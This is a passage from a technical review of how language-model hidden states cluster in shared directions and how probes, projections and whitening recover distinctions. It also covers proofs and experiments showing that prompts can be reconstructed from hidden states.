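Many attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, focus heavily on the first token. Each head copies a transformed version of the token's state, called a value vector, to later positions. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, the first token's value vectors have lengths near zero, so attending to it adds almost no common component to the later tokens' states.

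### Why ordinary tokens share a direction

The similarity between tokens in the middle of a sentence must therefore have another cause, and one proposed cause is how models learn rare words. Each training step lowers the scores of all the tokens that didn't come next, which pushes their vectors away from the current hidden state. Almost all the updates to a rare token's vector are pushes of this kind. Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021) argued that rare tokens therefore drift in a common direction, which makes a model's representations anisotropic.

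Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for anisotropy in models where this account doesn't predict it. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have a tiny vocabulary with few rare items, but every one they tested had a high average cosine in at least one layer. Some had higher averages than models with ordinary vocabularies. Transformers trained on speech had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the image models built from convolutions instead of attention had averages near zero.

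Godey and colleagues propose that attention makes the hidden states similar. Attention compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others by taking dot products, and it can focus sharply on one position only if some of these are large. Across the saved training checkpoints of a BERT-type model, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same or opposite directions, and the dot products grew. Godey and colleagues also added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, and attention became sharper as that vector grew. Hidden states may therefore develop a shared component because it sharpens attention.

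The evidence that attention contributes to anisotropy is stronger than the evidence that anisotropy is "inherent" to it, as the title claims. One of the image transformers, MiT, had average cosines near zero, so attention doesn't always produce anisotropy. Anisotropy can also occur without attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a state that it updates at each token. For ten sentences on subjects such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the model's token outputs for each sentence instead gave a cosine of only 0.45. Whether directions look nearly identical can evidently depend on which of a model's vectors one compares.

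A shared direction may be useful to the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reviews findings that spreading hidden states perfectly evenly across directions can conflict with clustering similar items and with separating classes by a flat boundary. It suggests that anisotropy may reflect a useful reduction in the number of directions a model relies on. This is compatible with Wind's suggestion that overlap helps the model generate text, but the paper concerns hidden states in general, not relationship nouns in particular.

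### Wind's variance figures don't match the cosines

Wind reports that the top direction accounts for 49.3% of the variance for relation words, and the top three together account for 86.4%. These figures conflict with the reported cosines if both describe the same states.

The inequality of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues holds for any matrix, so it also applies when the rows are the states of different words. If every pair of words has a cosine of at least 0.97, then $\alpha$, an average of squared cosines, is at least 0.97², or about 0.94. The top direction must then hold at least 94% of the total, regardless of the number of words or the lengths of their vectors. Wind reports 49.3%, which would require each word's typical cosine with the others to be no higher than about 0.70, far below the cosines that Wind gives.

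The calculation assumes that Wind left the average vector in the data. Many programs for this kind of analysis subtract it first, a step called centring, and then the bound no longer applies to the original cosines. In the three-vector example, the top direction holds 301/303, or 99.3%, of the total before centring, but centring leaves two directions that hold 50% each. Wind's 49.3% looks much more like a figure from centred data. The other likely explanation is that the decomposition used different states from the cosines, perhaps from an earlier layer where the words are further apart.

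If Wind did centre the data, subtracting the average removed the "relationship noun" component that the words share. The top three directions would then account for 86.4% of the differences among relation words, and the other directions would account for the remaining 13.6%.

This doesn't affect Wind's projection, which learned from target similarities rather than from the decomposition. But anyone who took the explanation literally and tried to isolate what distinguishes the words by deleting the top three directions from centred data would discard most of the differences between them.

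## How does a trained projection separate concepts that look alike?

Before the logistic function, a linear probe's scores for two hidden states $u$ and $v$ differ by

$$(w \cdot u + b) - (w \cdot v + b) = w \cdot (u - v)$$

A linear probe can separate "wife" and "brother" even when their hidden states have a cosine similarity of 0.99, because whatever the two states share, however large, cancels out in the difference between their probe scores.

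The shared component can still make the probe harder to train. Suppose every hidden state is either (100, 1) or (100, −1). Probes are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The steps must be small enough to keep the weight on the large coordinate stable, and the largest stable step is inversely proportional to the square of that coordinate. Here, that step is about 10,000 times smaller than the second weight alone would require, so training may stop before the second weight has grown enough to be useful. Many probes are also trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes the problem worse because a small difference needs a large weight. Wind's relation classifier could have failed in this way.

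### Changing which directions count

A linear projection multiplies every hidden state by a matrix $B$. The dot product of two projected vectors is

$$(Bu) \cdot (Bv) = u^\top B^\top B\, v = u^\top M v, \qquad M = B^\top B$$

The matrix $M$ replaces the ordinary dot product, which weights every direction equally, with one that weights some directions more than others. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) describes training a linear projection as learning a Mahalanobis metric, the standard name for a distance weighted in this way.

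For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. If $B$ multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 2, the vectors become (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their cosine drops to (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. Here $M$ weights the first coordinate by 0.01 and the second by 4.

If $B$ multiplies the second coordinate by 0.91 instead, the cosine is 0.09, about the average Wind reported after the projection. Other multipliers could give any value between −1 and 1. The new cosine therefore reflects the target the researcher chose, not how differently the model represents the two words. A suitable $B$ is easy to find for one pair, so a result is more informative if a single $B$ gives the right similarities for many words, including words absent from training.

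In a real model, the shared component rarely lies along a single coordinate, but a matrix can do more than rescale coordinates. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The first rotation can line up the shared direction with an axis, and the rescaling can then shrink it. Stretching a direction, however, also magnifies any noise along it.

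### Rescaling without labels

Mean subtraction and standardising work from the hidden states alone. But coordinates can also vary together, and standardising leaves those correlations in place. Whitening removes them as well:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean hidden state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Whitening subtracts the mean, finds the directions along which the states vary independently, and divides by the standard deviation along each. The version in the formula then rotates the result back to keep the new vectors as close as possible to the old ones. The weighting matrix $M$ for whitening is $\Sigma^{-1}$, so high-variance directions count for less.

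Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from 100,000 samples of text. Whitening reduced the average cosine between random GPT-2 vectors from 0.997 to nearly zero, mostly because subtracting the mean already brings the average close to zero. Whitening also affected tests of social bias, which use cosines to measure, for example, whether men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers. Across 70 combinations of model and test, it changed whether the result was statistically significant in over 30% of cases.

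Whitening needs a lot of data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates each layer's covariance matrix from 600 hidden states. In a model with 2,560 coordinates, like Qwen3-4B, 600 states would leave at least 1,961 directions with no measured variance, and whitening would divide by zero. The paper avoids this by adding 0.001 to the variance in every direction. A direction with no measured variance then gets a weight of 1,000, compared with about 1 for a direction with a variance of 1, so the result can depend heavily on the constant. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) avoids inverting a covariance matrix for this reason and divides the distance between two class averages by the classes' overall spread.

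Sometimes a simple correction is enough to separate similar concepts. In *ProjAgent* (2026), a system that finds code with similar logic, the cosines between projected hidden states were high even for unrelated steps. Removing the dominant shared direction made the cosines much more useful for distinguishing steps.

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 30 characters in 15-turn conversations, and tried to identify the character from the hidden state just before each reply. One method looked for the most similar states by cosine, and the other used a linear probe. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5.

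| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine on the original states | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cosine in the 10 directions with most variance | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Cosine in 10 directions taken from the probe | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Subtracting the mean changed the cosine scores by less than 0.005, and removing up to 25 of the highest-variance directions didn't improve them. Ten directions chosen using labels closed more than half the gap to the probe. The test conversations were new, but the characters and topics also appeared in training, so the scores don't show whether the directions would work on new topics.

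The projection was much less useful for rating the sentiment of single sentences on a five-point scale. It raised the AUC by 0.013 for Qwen3-8B and lowered it for the other two models. Cosine similarity already performed close to the probe on this task, so there was little left to recover.

### Choosing a direction with labels

The simplest way to use labels is to subtract the average hidden state of one class from that of another. Whatever the classes have in common cancels out, and the difference can serve as a probe's weight vector.

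Wind used a variant of this method to find the subject of a sentence. The formula subtracts the verb's hidden state from those of subjects and objects before comparing their averages. If both averages come from the same sentences, the verb terms cancel, leaving the average subject minus the average object. A word's position before or after the verb acts as its label, although Wind calls the method self-supervised. The method found the right subject in 23 of 25 validation cases when combined with a second direction that separates nouns from words like "the".

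A difference of averages ignores how much the examples in each class vary. Suppose two classes differ on average by 2 in one coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 in another, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. Projecting onto the difference vector (2, 1) relies mostly on the first coordinate and separates the classes by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The second coordinate alone would separate them by ten standard deviations. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, can learn to rely on the second coordinate because it fits the individual examples rather than the averages.

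Even then, the direction depends on what the researcher contrasts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each separated sentences about one moral theme, such as care or loyalty, from neutral sentences. The six weight vectors had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If the similarity comes from one shared component, that component makes up about 26% of each vector's squared length. The "care" probe would then partly detect moral content in general, which helps it reject neutral sentences but wouldn't help it distinguish care from loyalty. (Each probe had only 64 training examples for 2,049 adjustable numbers, so the directions are also somewhat uncertain.)

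A projection can also learn from targets for pairs of vectors, such as how far apart they should be. Wind's word-level projection learns this way.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | Hidden states only | Removes a constant shared component |
| Standardisation | Hidden states only | Gives every coordinate equal spread |
| Whitening | Hidden states only | Gives every direction equal spread |
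| Difference of class means | A class for each example | Finds one direction |
| Logistic regression | A class for each example | Finds a direction that allows for spread |
| Distance or similarity training | A target for each pair, or labels that imply one | Reshapes the whole space |

### Matching distances in a sentence's grammar

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained a projection whose distances matched grammatical distances, measured as the number of links between two words in a dependency tree. The tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The brother of my wife called", "wife" depends on "of", "of" on "brother", and "brother" on "called". "Wife" is next to "called" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "brother" is only one link away.

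The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that makes the squared distance between two projected words match the number of links between them, $d_T(i,j)$. Training minimises the gap over all pairs of words in each sentence of length $n$, and adds up the results over all sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{\text{sentences}} \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \Big|$$

The same $B$ has to work for every sentence. For a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning computed the projected distances and connected all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many links matched those in the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences.

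| Vectors given to the probe | Correct links |
|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after an untrained network layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The most useful comparison is with the untrained layer, which mixes information between words as ELMo does but has learned nothing about language. The probe was trained on the same sentences in both cases, so its training data can't explain the 17-point advantage of ELMo's trained layer. The probe's accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had between 64 and 128 output coordinates, although the hidden states had 768 or 1,024.

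Ordinary distance can't represent most trees, which is a reason to use squared distance instead. Suppose a word has three neighbours, each one link away from it and two links from each other. Two neighbours can be two units apart only if they are on opposite sides of the word, and three neighbours can't all be opposite one another. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) showed in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that squared distance avoids this problem. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

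*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances don't capture the type or direction of a grammatical link. A probe could place "brother" one link from "called" without showing which word depends on the other, or that "brother" is the subject.

### Separating the senses of a word

Coenen and colleagues also trained a projection to separate different meanings of the same word, such as the "bark" of a dog and the "bark" of a tree. Their loss was roughly the average cosine between different senses minus the average cosine between uses of the same sense, so training pushed different senses apart and pulled uses of the same sense together. They clamped each average in the loss to within 0.1 of its starting value, so moving it further did not reduce the loss. Without this limit, training only pushed clusters that were already well separated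 further apart.

The training data came from SemCor, a collection of texts with a dictionary sense marked for each word. To label a word in a new sentence, the classifier compared the word's BERT-base vector with the average vector for each sense and chose the nearest. This scored 71.1 out of 100 without a projection and 71.5 with the best projection. Always choosing the most common sense scored 64.8.

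The projection added little at the last layer because BERT had already separated the senses well there. The gains were larger at earlier layers. Coenen and colleagues also compared each trained projection with a random one of the same size:

| Output coordinates | Trained projection | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| 128 | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| 64 | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| 16 | 65.3% | 61.0% |

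The trained projection kept its full accuracy with 128 coordinates, and a random projection to 128 coordinates lost only about a point. Much of the compression therefore needed no special directions, so the trained projection's accuracy alone doesn't show that word senses occupy a small, special part of the space. Training mattered more when fewer coordinates remained.

A projection also can't undo all of context's effects on a hidden state. When Coenen and colleagues joined two sentences that used the same word in different senses, the share of words closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.4% to 8.2%. The trained projection reduced the 8.2% only to 7.3%.

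### Newer projections for frozen models

More recent projections use the same idea to improve search. Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, studied eleven frozen text embedders, which turn a whole text into one vector that can be compared with others. Linear probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with up to 91.3% accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity between two sentences was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher when they had the same sentiment than when they had opposite sentiments.

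Sentiment accounts for little of the variance in sentence embeddings. In the four embedders for which Naser Moghadasi reports a figure, the direction between the average positive and average negative sentence accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the variance. A probe can separate positive from negative sentences because it can give that direction a large weight, which cosine similarity doesn't do.

To change this, Naser Moghadasi trained a small two-layer network on 4,000 labelled sentences, with a loss that pulls sentences with the same label together and pushes sentences with different labels apart. The sentiment direction then held at least 85% of the variance. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedder, the quality of searches for sentences with the same sentiment rose from 64.3 to 90.3, on a scale where random ordering scores about 50. A probe could already read most of the sentiment before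 training, and its accuracy rose only from 91.3% to 92.9%, so the network mainly made sentiment matter more when embeddings are compared.

A projection can also cause collapse. In *CoRoVA* (2025), a code-completion system, a small network projected an encoder's vectors into a form that a language model could use. The cosines between the encoder's vectors were spread between 0 and 1, but after the projection almost all the vectors pointed the same way. An extra loss fixed this by matching the cosines after the projection to those before it. This loss has nearly the same form as Wind's, but its target was the encoder's own similarities, so it preserved distinctions that were already clear in the input vectors.

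### When a linear map fails

Some distinctions don't fit a linear probe's flat boundary. Suppose four groups of texts lie along a single line in the hidden-state space:

| Position on the line | Mentions food | Mentions a country |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | No | No |
| −1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

A boundary at 0 separates texts about food from the rest. No single boundary separates the texts that mention a country, because they lie in the middle with other texts on both sides. A linear projection can't fix this, since it can only stretch, shrink or flip the line. Squaring the positions -3, -1, 1 and 3 gives 9, 1, 1 and 9, and a boundary at 5 then works. A small neural network can learn a similar function, such as the distance from zero.

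A 2026 puzzle for people learning AI safety used this arrangement in a small text classifier that detects eight features, including food, countries and questions. For seven of them, a linear probe on a 64-dimensional hidden layer had an AUC of at least 0.99. For countries, its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing, while a small neural network reached 0.99. The country feature lay along the food direction. The sign of a text's position along that direction indicated food, and a position near zero indicated a country. The squared position alone predicted countries with an AUC of 0.98. Food and countries occurred independently in the test texts, so the result didn't come from a correlation between them.

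The puzzle proves that a feature can be present even when a linear probe fails to find it. Because the example was chosen to be tricky, we can't infer from it how often large language models store features this way.

The drawback of a more flexible probe is that it can compute the distinction itself instead of finding it in a simple form. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural network to recover more grammatical links than their matrix, but they chose the matrix to test a narrow claim, that one fixed way of measuring distance reveals the tree. In Naser Moghadasi's case, a linear probe could already detect sentiment, so a linear projection might have worked nearly as well as the two-layer network, but he didn't test one.

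### Recovering categories within categories

Some concepts are nested: Japan is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) tests whether linear maps can recover such relations in four models from the Llama and Qwen3 families. The tests cover five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

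The researchers fitted a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. To fit each map, they measured how small changes to the hidden state of a child concept, such as Osaka, affect the state from which the model predicts its parent, Japan. They averaged these measurements to get a matrix that approximates the step from child to parent. They then applied the matrix in reverse to turn the parent's hidden state into a direction among the child states. To classify a new child, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's state.

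Because the direction comes from the parent's own state, the method can handle parents that were not in the data used to fit the matrix. For locations, Sakata and colleagues fitted the matrix on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the right parent for 68% of locations, 89% of people and 93% of organisations, but only 52% of research topics. A standard linear classifier scored lower in every domain, even though its training data included some of the test examples. All these figures cover only relations that the model could identify in a multiple-choice test.

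Each level has its own map, and nothing in the method keeps their answers consistent, so the maps can contradict one another. One map placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, while the next correctly placed it in Eastern Asia. The maps also classified dolphins as both cetaceans and fish.

Performance was best when the reversed matrix used about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand in the hidden states. The performance score combines how well the directions capture the hierarchy with how well they change the model's predictions, so reading the hierarchy alone may need fewer dimensions. Using more dimensions made the results worse, probably because reversing a matrix means dividing by its scaling factors, and dividing by the smallest ones magnifies noise, as in whitening.

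The directions used for locations overlapped little with those used for people or organisms, but a map fitted in one domain often identified parents in another fairly well. It was much less effective at changing the model's predictions there. Sakata and colleagues also report that the hierarchies have a similar overall shape across domains, and a different shape from ordinary nouns. However, the hierarchy vectors, unlike the noun vectors, had passed through the fitted maps, so the maps could have produced some of the similarity.

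### What the choice of target decides

Wind's word-level projection recovers which word the text contained. It is trained to match the similarities between input embeddings, and two uses of "bark" have the same input embedding, so their target similarity is 1 whether the text is about dogs or trees. The word-sense projection of Coenen and colleagues recovers what the word meant in context, so it would push the hidden states for the two uses apart.

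A projection that perfectly recovered the input embeddings would only reproduce similarities already in the embedding matrix. Wind's memory system has the user's text, so for a word that is a single token, like "wife", it could look up the embedding directly. Projecting the hidden state is more useful when the original text is unavailable, or when the goal is to test whether the hidden state still identifies the word.

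Training on category labels would instead draw together words that share a label. Wind's system files both a wife and a husband under "spouse", so a projection trained on its labels would move the two words closer together, even though their input embeddings differ. A "family member" label would draw in "brother" too. The resulting groups reflect the categories the researcher chose, and the model may organise the same words differently.

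Distinctions that the labels leave out may become harder to find. After Naser Moghadasi trained the embedders' vectors to group sentences by sentiment, the vectors' agreement with human ratings of general similarity in meaning fell by 38 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Attaching the original vector to the new one reduced the drop to between 2 and 12 points.

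## Do the late layers destroy the distinction or only make it harder to read?

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last-token states of different prompts almost certainly still differ after the last layer. But the difference can be too small to represent at a computer's numerical precision, or take a form that a linear probe can't use.

### Why different prompts almost never collide

Take two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final last-token state that a model with weights $\theta$ produces for $s$. The squared distance between the two states is

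$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide for exactly those weights at which $g$ is zero.

Every part of a standard transformer is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near any point. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so $g$ is too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area.

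One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that $g$ is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues pick weights that reduce the final state to the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. If the first difference comes earlier, they pick weights that make one attention head copy the differing token to the last position.

The weights that make two prompts collide form a set with no volume, so the random weights that training starts from have probability zero of landing in it. A gradient step could only create collisions by moving a whole region of starting points into that set. It can't do this, because the step is an analytic map that almost everywhere stretches and bends the space of weights without flattening it. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so the argument covers all pairs at once.

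Someone could still build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also assumes idealised training. Von Strauss points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) that it doesn't cover gradient clipping, which caps the size of a training step, or low-precision updates. Both are common, so the tests matter as much as the theorem for real models.

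Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, about 5 billion pairs in all. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the network and 0.620 after the last layer. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. None of the resulting 343 billion pairs per model collided.

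Hidden states get longer with depth, which increases every distance between prompts. When von Strauss corrected for length in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, the separation between the closest prompts stayed roughly the same from layer to layer, so by this measure the late layers neither merge prompts nor push them apart.

### Recovering the text from the states

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer.

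Suppose the vocabulary is just "a", "b" and "c", and the hidden prompt is "a b". The state at the first position depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and finds that only "a" reproduces the recorded state. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" reproduces the state at the second position. A three-token prompt would need one more round with three candidates.

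Working left to right keeps the search short. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, although there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT also uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

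A less direct search did worse on similar data. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjusted a continuous input vector until it reproduced the recorded state in GPT-2's last layer, and only then looked for a matching token nearby. How often this recovered a whole 10-token prompt depended on the effort they allowed:

| Search steps per token | Candidate tokens | Source of prompts | Prompts recovered exactly |
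|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10% |
| 600 | 100 | Web pages | 35% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Web pages | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | Web pages | 97.5% |

SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a direct comparison, so the hidden states did contain the tokens that the search missed. SIPIT was also at least 27 times faster. The search recovered content words almost perfectly and mostly missed common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

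At each position, both methods already have the earlier tokens and need to recover only one more. The theorem suggests that the last state alone is enough, in principle, to identify the whole prompt. Recovering the prompt that way is harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for it to future work.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to recover text approximately from a single last-token state. They trained a small network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to convert the state into input vectors for a second language model, which then wrote out the text. On new 16-token passages, this method recovered only about half the tokens, even though in exact arithmetic the state almost surely determines all 16. With longer passages, it recovered a smaller share of the tokens but still preserved the general meaning fairly well.

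### Information that a particular reader can use

Information theory measures what a hidden state reveals about a text by their mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the text. Let $X$ be the text and $Z_\ell$ the states at all positions after layer $\ell$. Each layer computes its states from those of the layer below, so

$$I(X; Z_{\ell+1}) \le I(X; Z_\ell) \le H(X)$$

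where $H(X)$ is the total uncertainty about the text. This is the data processing inequality, the formal version of the rule that no layer can add information about the input.

If the final states identify the prompt, every $\le$ is an equality. Mutual information is then the same at every layer, so it can't explain why a probe succeeds at one layer and fails at another.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a measure that can. It starts with a class $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, such as all linear probes, each of which converts a state into probabilities for some property $Y$. The usable information is

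$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

The last term is the average of $-\log_2 p$ for the best reader in the class, where $p$ is the probability that reader assigns to the correct answer. The term before it is the same average for the best reader that isn't given the state.

Suppose half the sentences in a collection are about a wife and half about a brother. Without the hidden state, the best prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the best linear probe always gives the correct word a probability of 0.9, 0.15 bits remain, so linear probes can use 0.85 bits. If no linear probe does better than 0.5, they can use none, even when the mutual information between the hidden state and the word is a full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this can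 happen when a representation encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form. The small text classifier that hid countries along its food direction is an example.

Usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a reader with limited computing power can't use it until it is decrypted. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also gives this example. Similarly, a layer can raise or lower the information a linear probe can use without changing the mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

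A linear probe also needs larger weights to separate states that are closer together. To give one state a probability of 10% and another 90%, the probe must give them scores that differ by 4.4 before the logistic function, so its weight vector must have a length of at least 4.4 divided by the distance between the states. A length of 0.04 is enough for two states 99 units apart, as "wife" and "brother" would be if their states had length 700. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B would need a length of 7 at the last layer and about 4,400 at the first. A penalty on large weights would rule out a length of 4,400.

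The same limit applies to the model's own layers. *TIDE* (2026) considers two tokens whose states are a distance $\delta$ apart when they enter a layer's multilayer perceptron. If the perceptron can magnify distances by at most a factor $L$, its outputs for the two tokens differ by no more than $L\delta$, however many parameters it has. In the paper's measurements, the states of different tokens within a category stayed close through most of the model and moved apart in the last few layers. The main exception was numbers, which stayed close even at the end. These are raw distances, so the growing length of the states may account for some of the late separation.

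### Does training merge contexts with the same continuation?

Next-token training favors separating two contexts only to the extent that their continuations differ. This applies directly at the last layer, where a state feeds only the unembedding. If "My wife is" and "My brother is" had exactly the same continuations, giving them separate final states would not improve the model's predictions.

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of merging in image classifiers, which they called neural collapse. When training continues after a classifier stops making errors, the final vectors for all images of a class converge on the class average. The class averages spread out at equal angles, and the classifier's weights line up with them. In a language model, each possible next token acts as a class, so complete neural collapse would give every context followed by "kind" the same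 final state.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for this tendency in 230 small models trained on simple children's stories. The states of contexts with the same next token clustered more tightly in larger and longer-trained models, which also predicted new text better. The clustering was far from complete, and Wu and Papyan didn't expect it to be. Over half the stories begin "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continue with a comma, so the same context belongs to several next-token classes and its single state can't equal the average of each class.

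Some of the trend with model size may also come from how Wu and Papyan measured it. The standard ratio divides the spread within two classes by the squared distance between their averages. Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance a second time. If every vector doubled in length, the standard ratio would stay the same, but theirs would fall to a quarter. They report that the class averages were longer in wider models.

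For this reason, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) retracts a scaling trend reported in an earlier version. The new version splits hidden-state variance into shares, which don't depend on units. In 13 of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, 79% to 91% of the variance one layer before the last came from differences among contexts with the same next token. In the other model, GPT-2 XL, the figure was 69%. The share showed no consistent trend with model size, so larger models were not closer to collapse.

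Abrahao also proves that some of this spread is unavoidable. Consider a model choosing between two tokens, such as "he" and "she". Let $\bar q$ be the average probability of "she" within the pair, $I$ the information that the context provides about the choice, and $R$ an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two unembedding rows. The average squared distance of the states from their mean, $D$, then satisfies

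$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I$$

This is because the choice depends on the dot product of the state with the difference between the rows. If the probabilities vary with context, the dot product must vary too, so the states must differ. For example, suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 in half the contexts, perhaps after a mention of a wife, and 0.1 in the other half. Then $\bar q$ is 0.5 and $I$ is 0.37 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), so with $R = 1$ the spread is at least 1.5.

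The inequality protects a distinction only to the extent that the distinction affects the choice of the next token. It also accounts for little of the spread Abrahao measured. Among 286 pairs of tokens, the variance that the proof bounds most directly was typically 21 times the required minimum. Abrahao interprets the excess as stored context, which is plausible, but a large variance alone doesn't show that the excess contains anything useful.

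Abrahao's results over the course of training are also evidence against a steady collapse. In an artificial setting with one correct next token per context, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) had found that groupings by meaning appear early and then dissolve. In Pythia, the share of variance explained by broad categories of next token peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5% to 7% by mid-training. It then partly recovered in four of six model sizes.

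A distinction can also remain readable after its share of the training signal declines. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. They also measured what share of the training signal lay along the probes' directions. For parts of speech and several other properties, this share peaked within roughly the first thousand steps and then declined, while probe accuracy usually kept rising. But the share stayed above zero, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a distinction with no effect on the loss.

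Even the output doesn't merge different prompts exactly. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the injectivity theorem from hidden states to next-token probabilities. A related result comes from Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$ with unembedding rows $w_i$ and $w_j$,

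$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities gives a linear equation for the normalised final state. In Qwen3-4B, the probabilities of 2,561 suitable tokens would give the 2,560 equations needed to solve for that state. The output therefore preserves everything in the final state except its length.

Recovering the prompt from the model's next-token probabilities is harder. Nazir and colleagues trained a model that recovered 24% of unseen Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly from the probabilities for the first generated token. A version trained on longer outputs recovered 51% using 64 generated tokens. Later tokens help because they carry information about parts of the prompt that had little influence on the first token.

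### When states become equal in practice

Long, repetitive inputs can cause real information loss. Attention computes a weighted average, and one token among many has little effect on an average. Suppose a head attends equally to 999 ones and one zero and outputs their average, 0.999. The 16-bit number format bf16, which many language models use, rounds this to 1, the same result as for a string with no zero.

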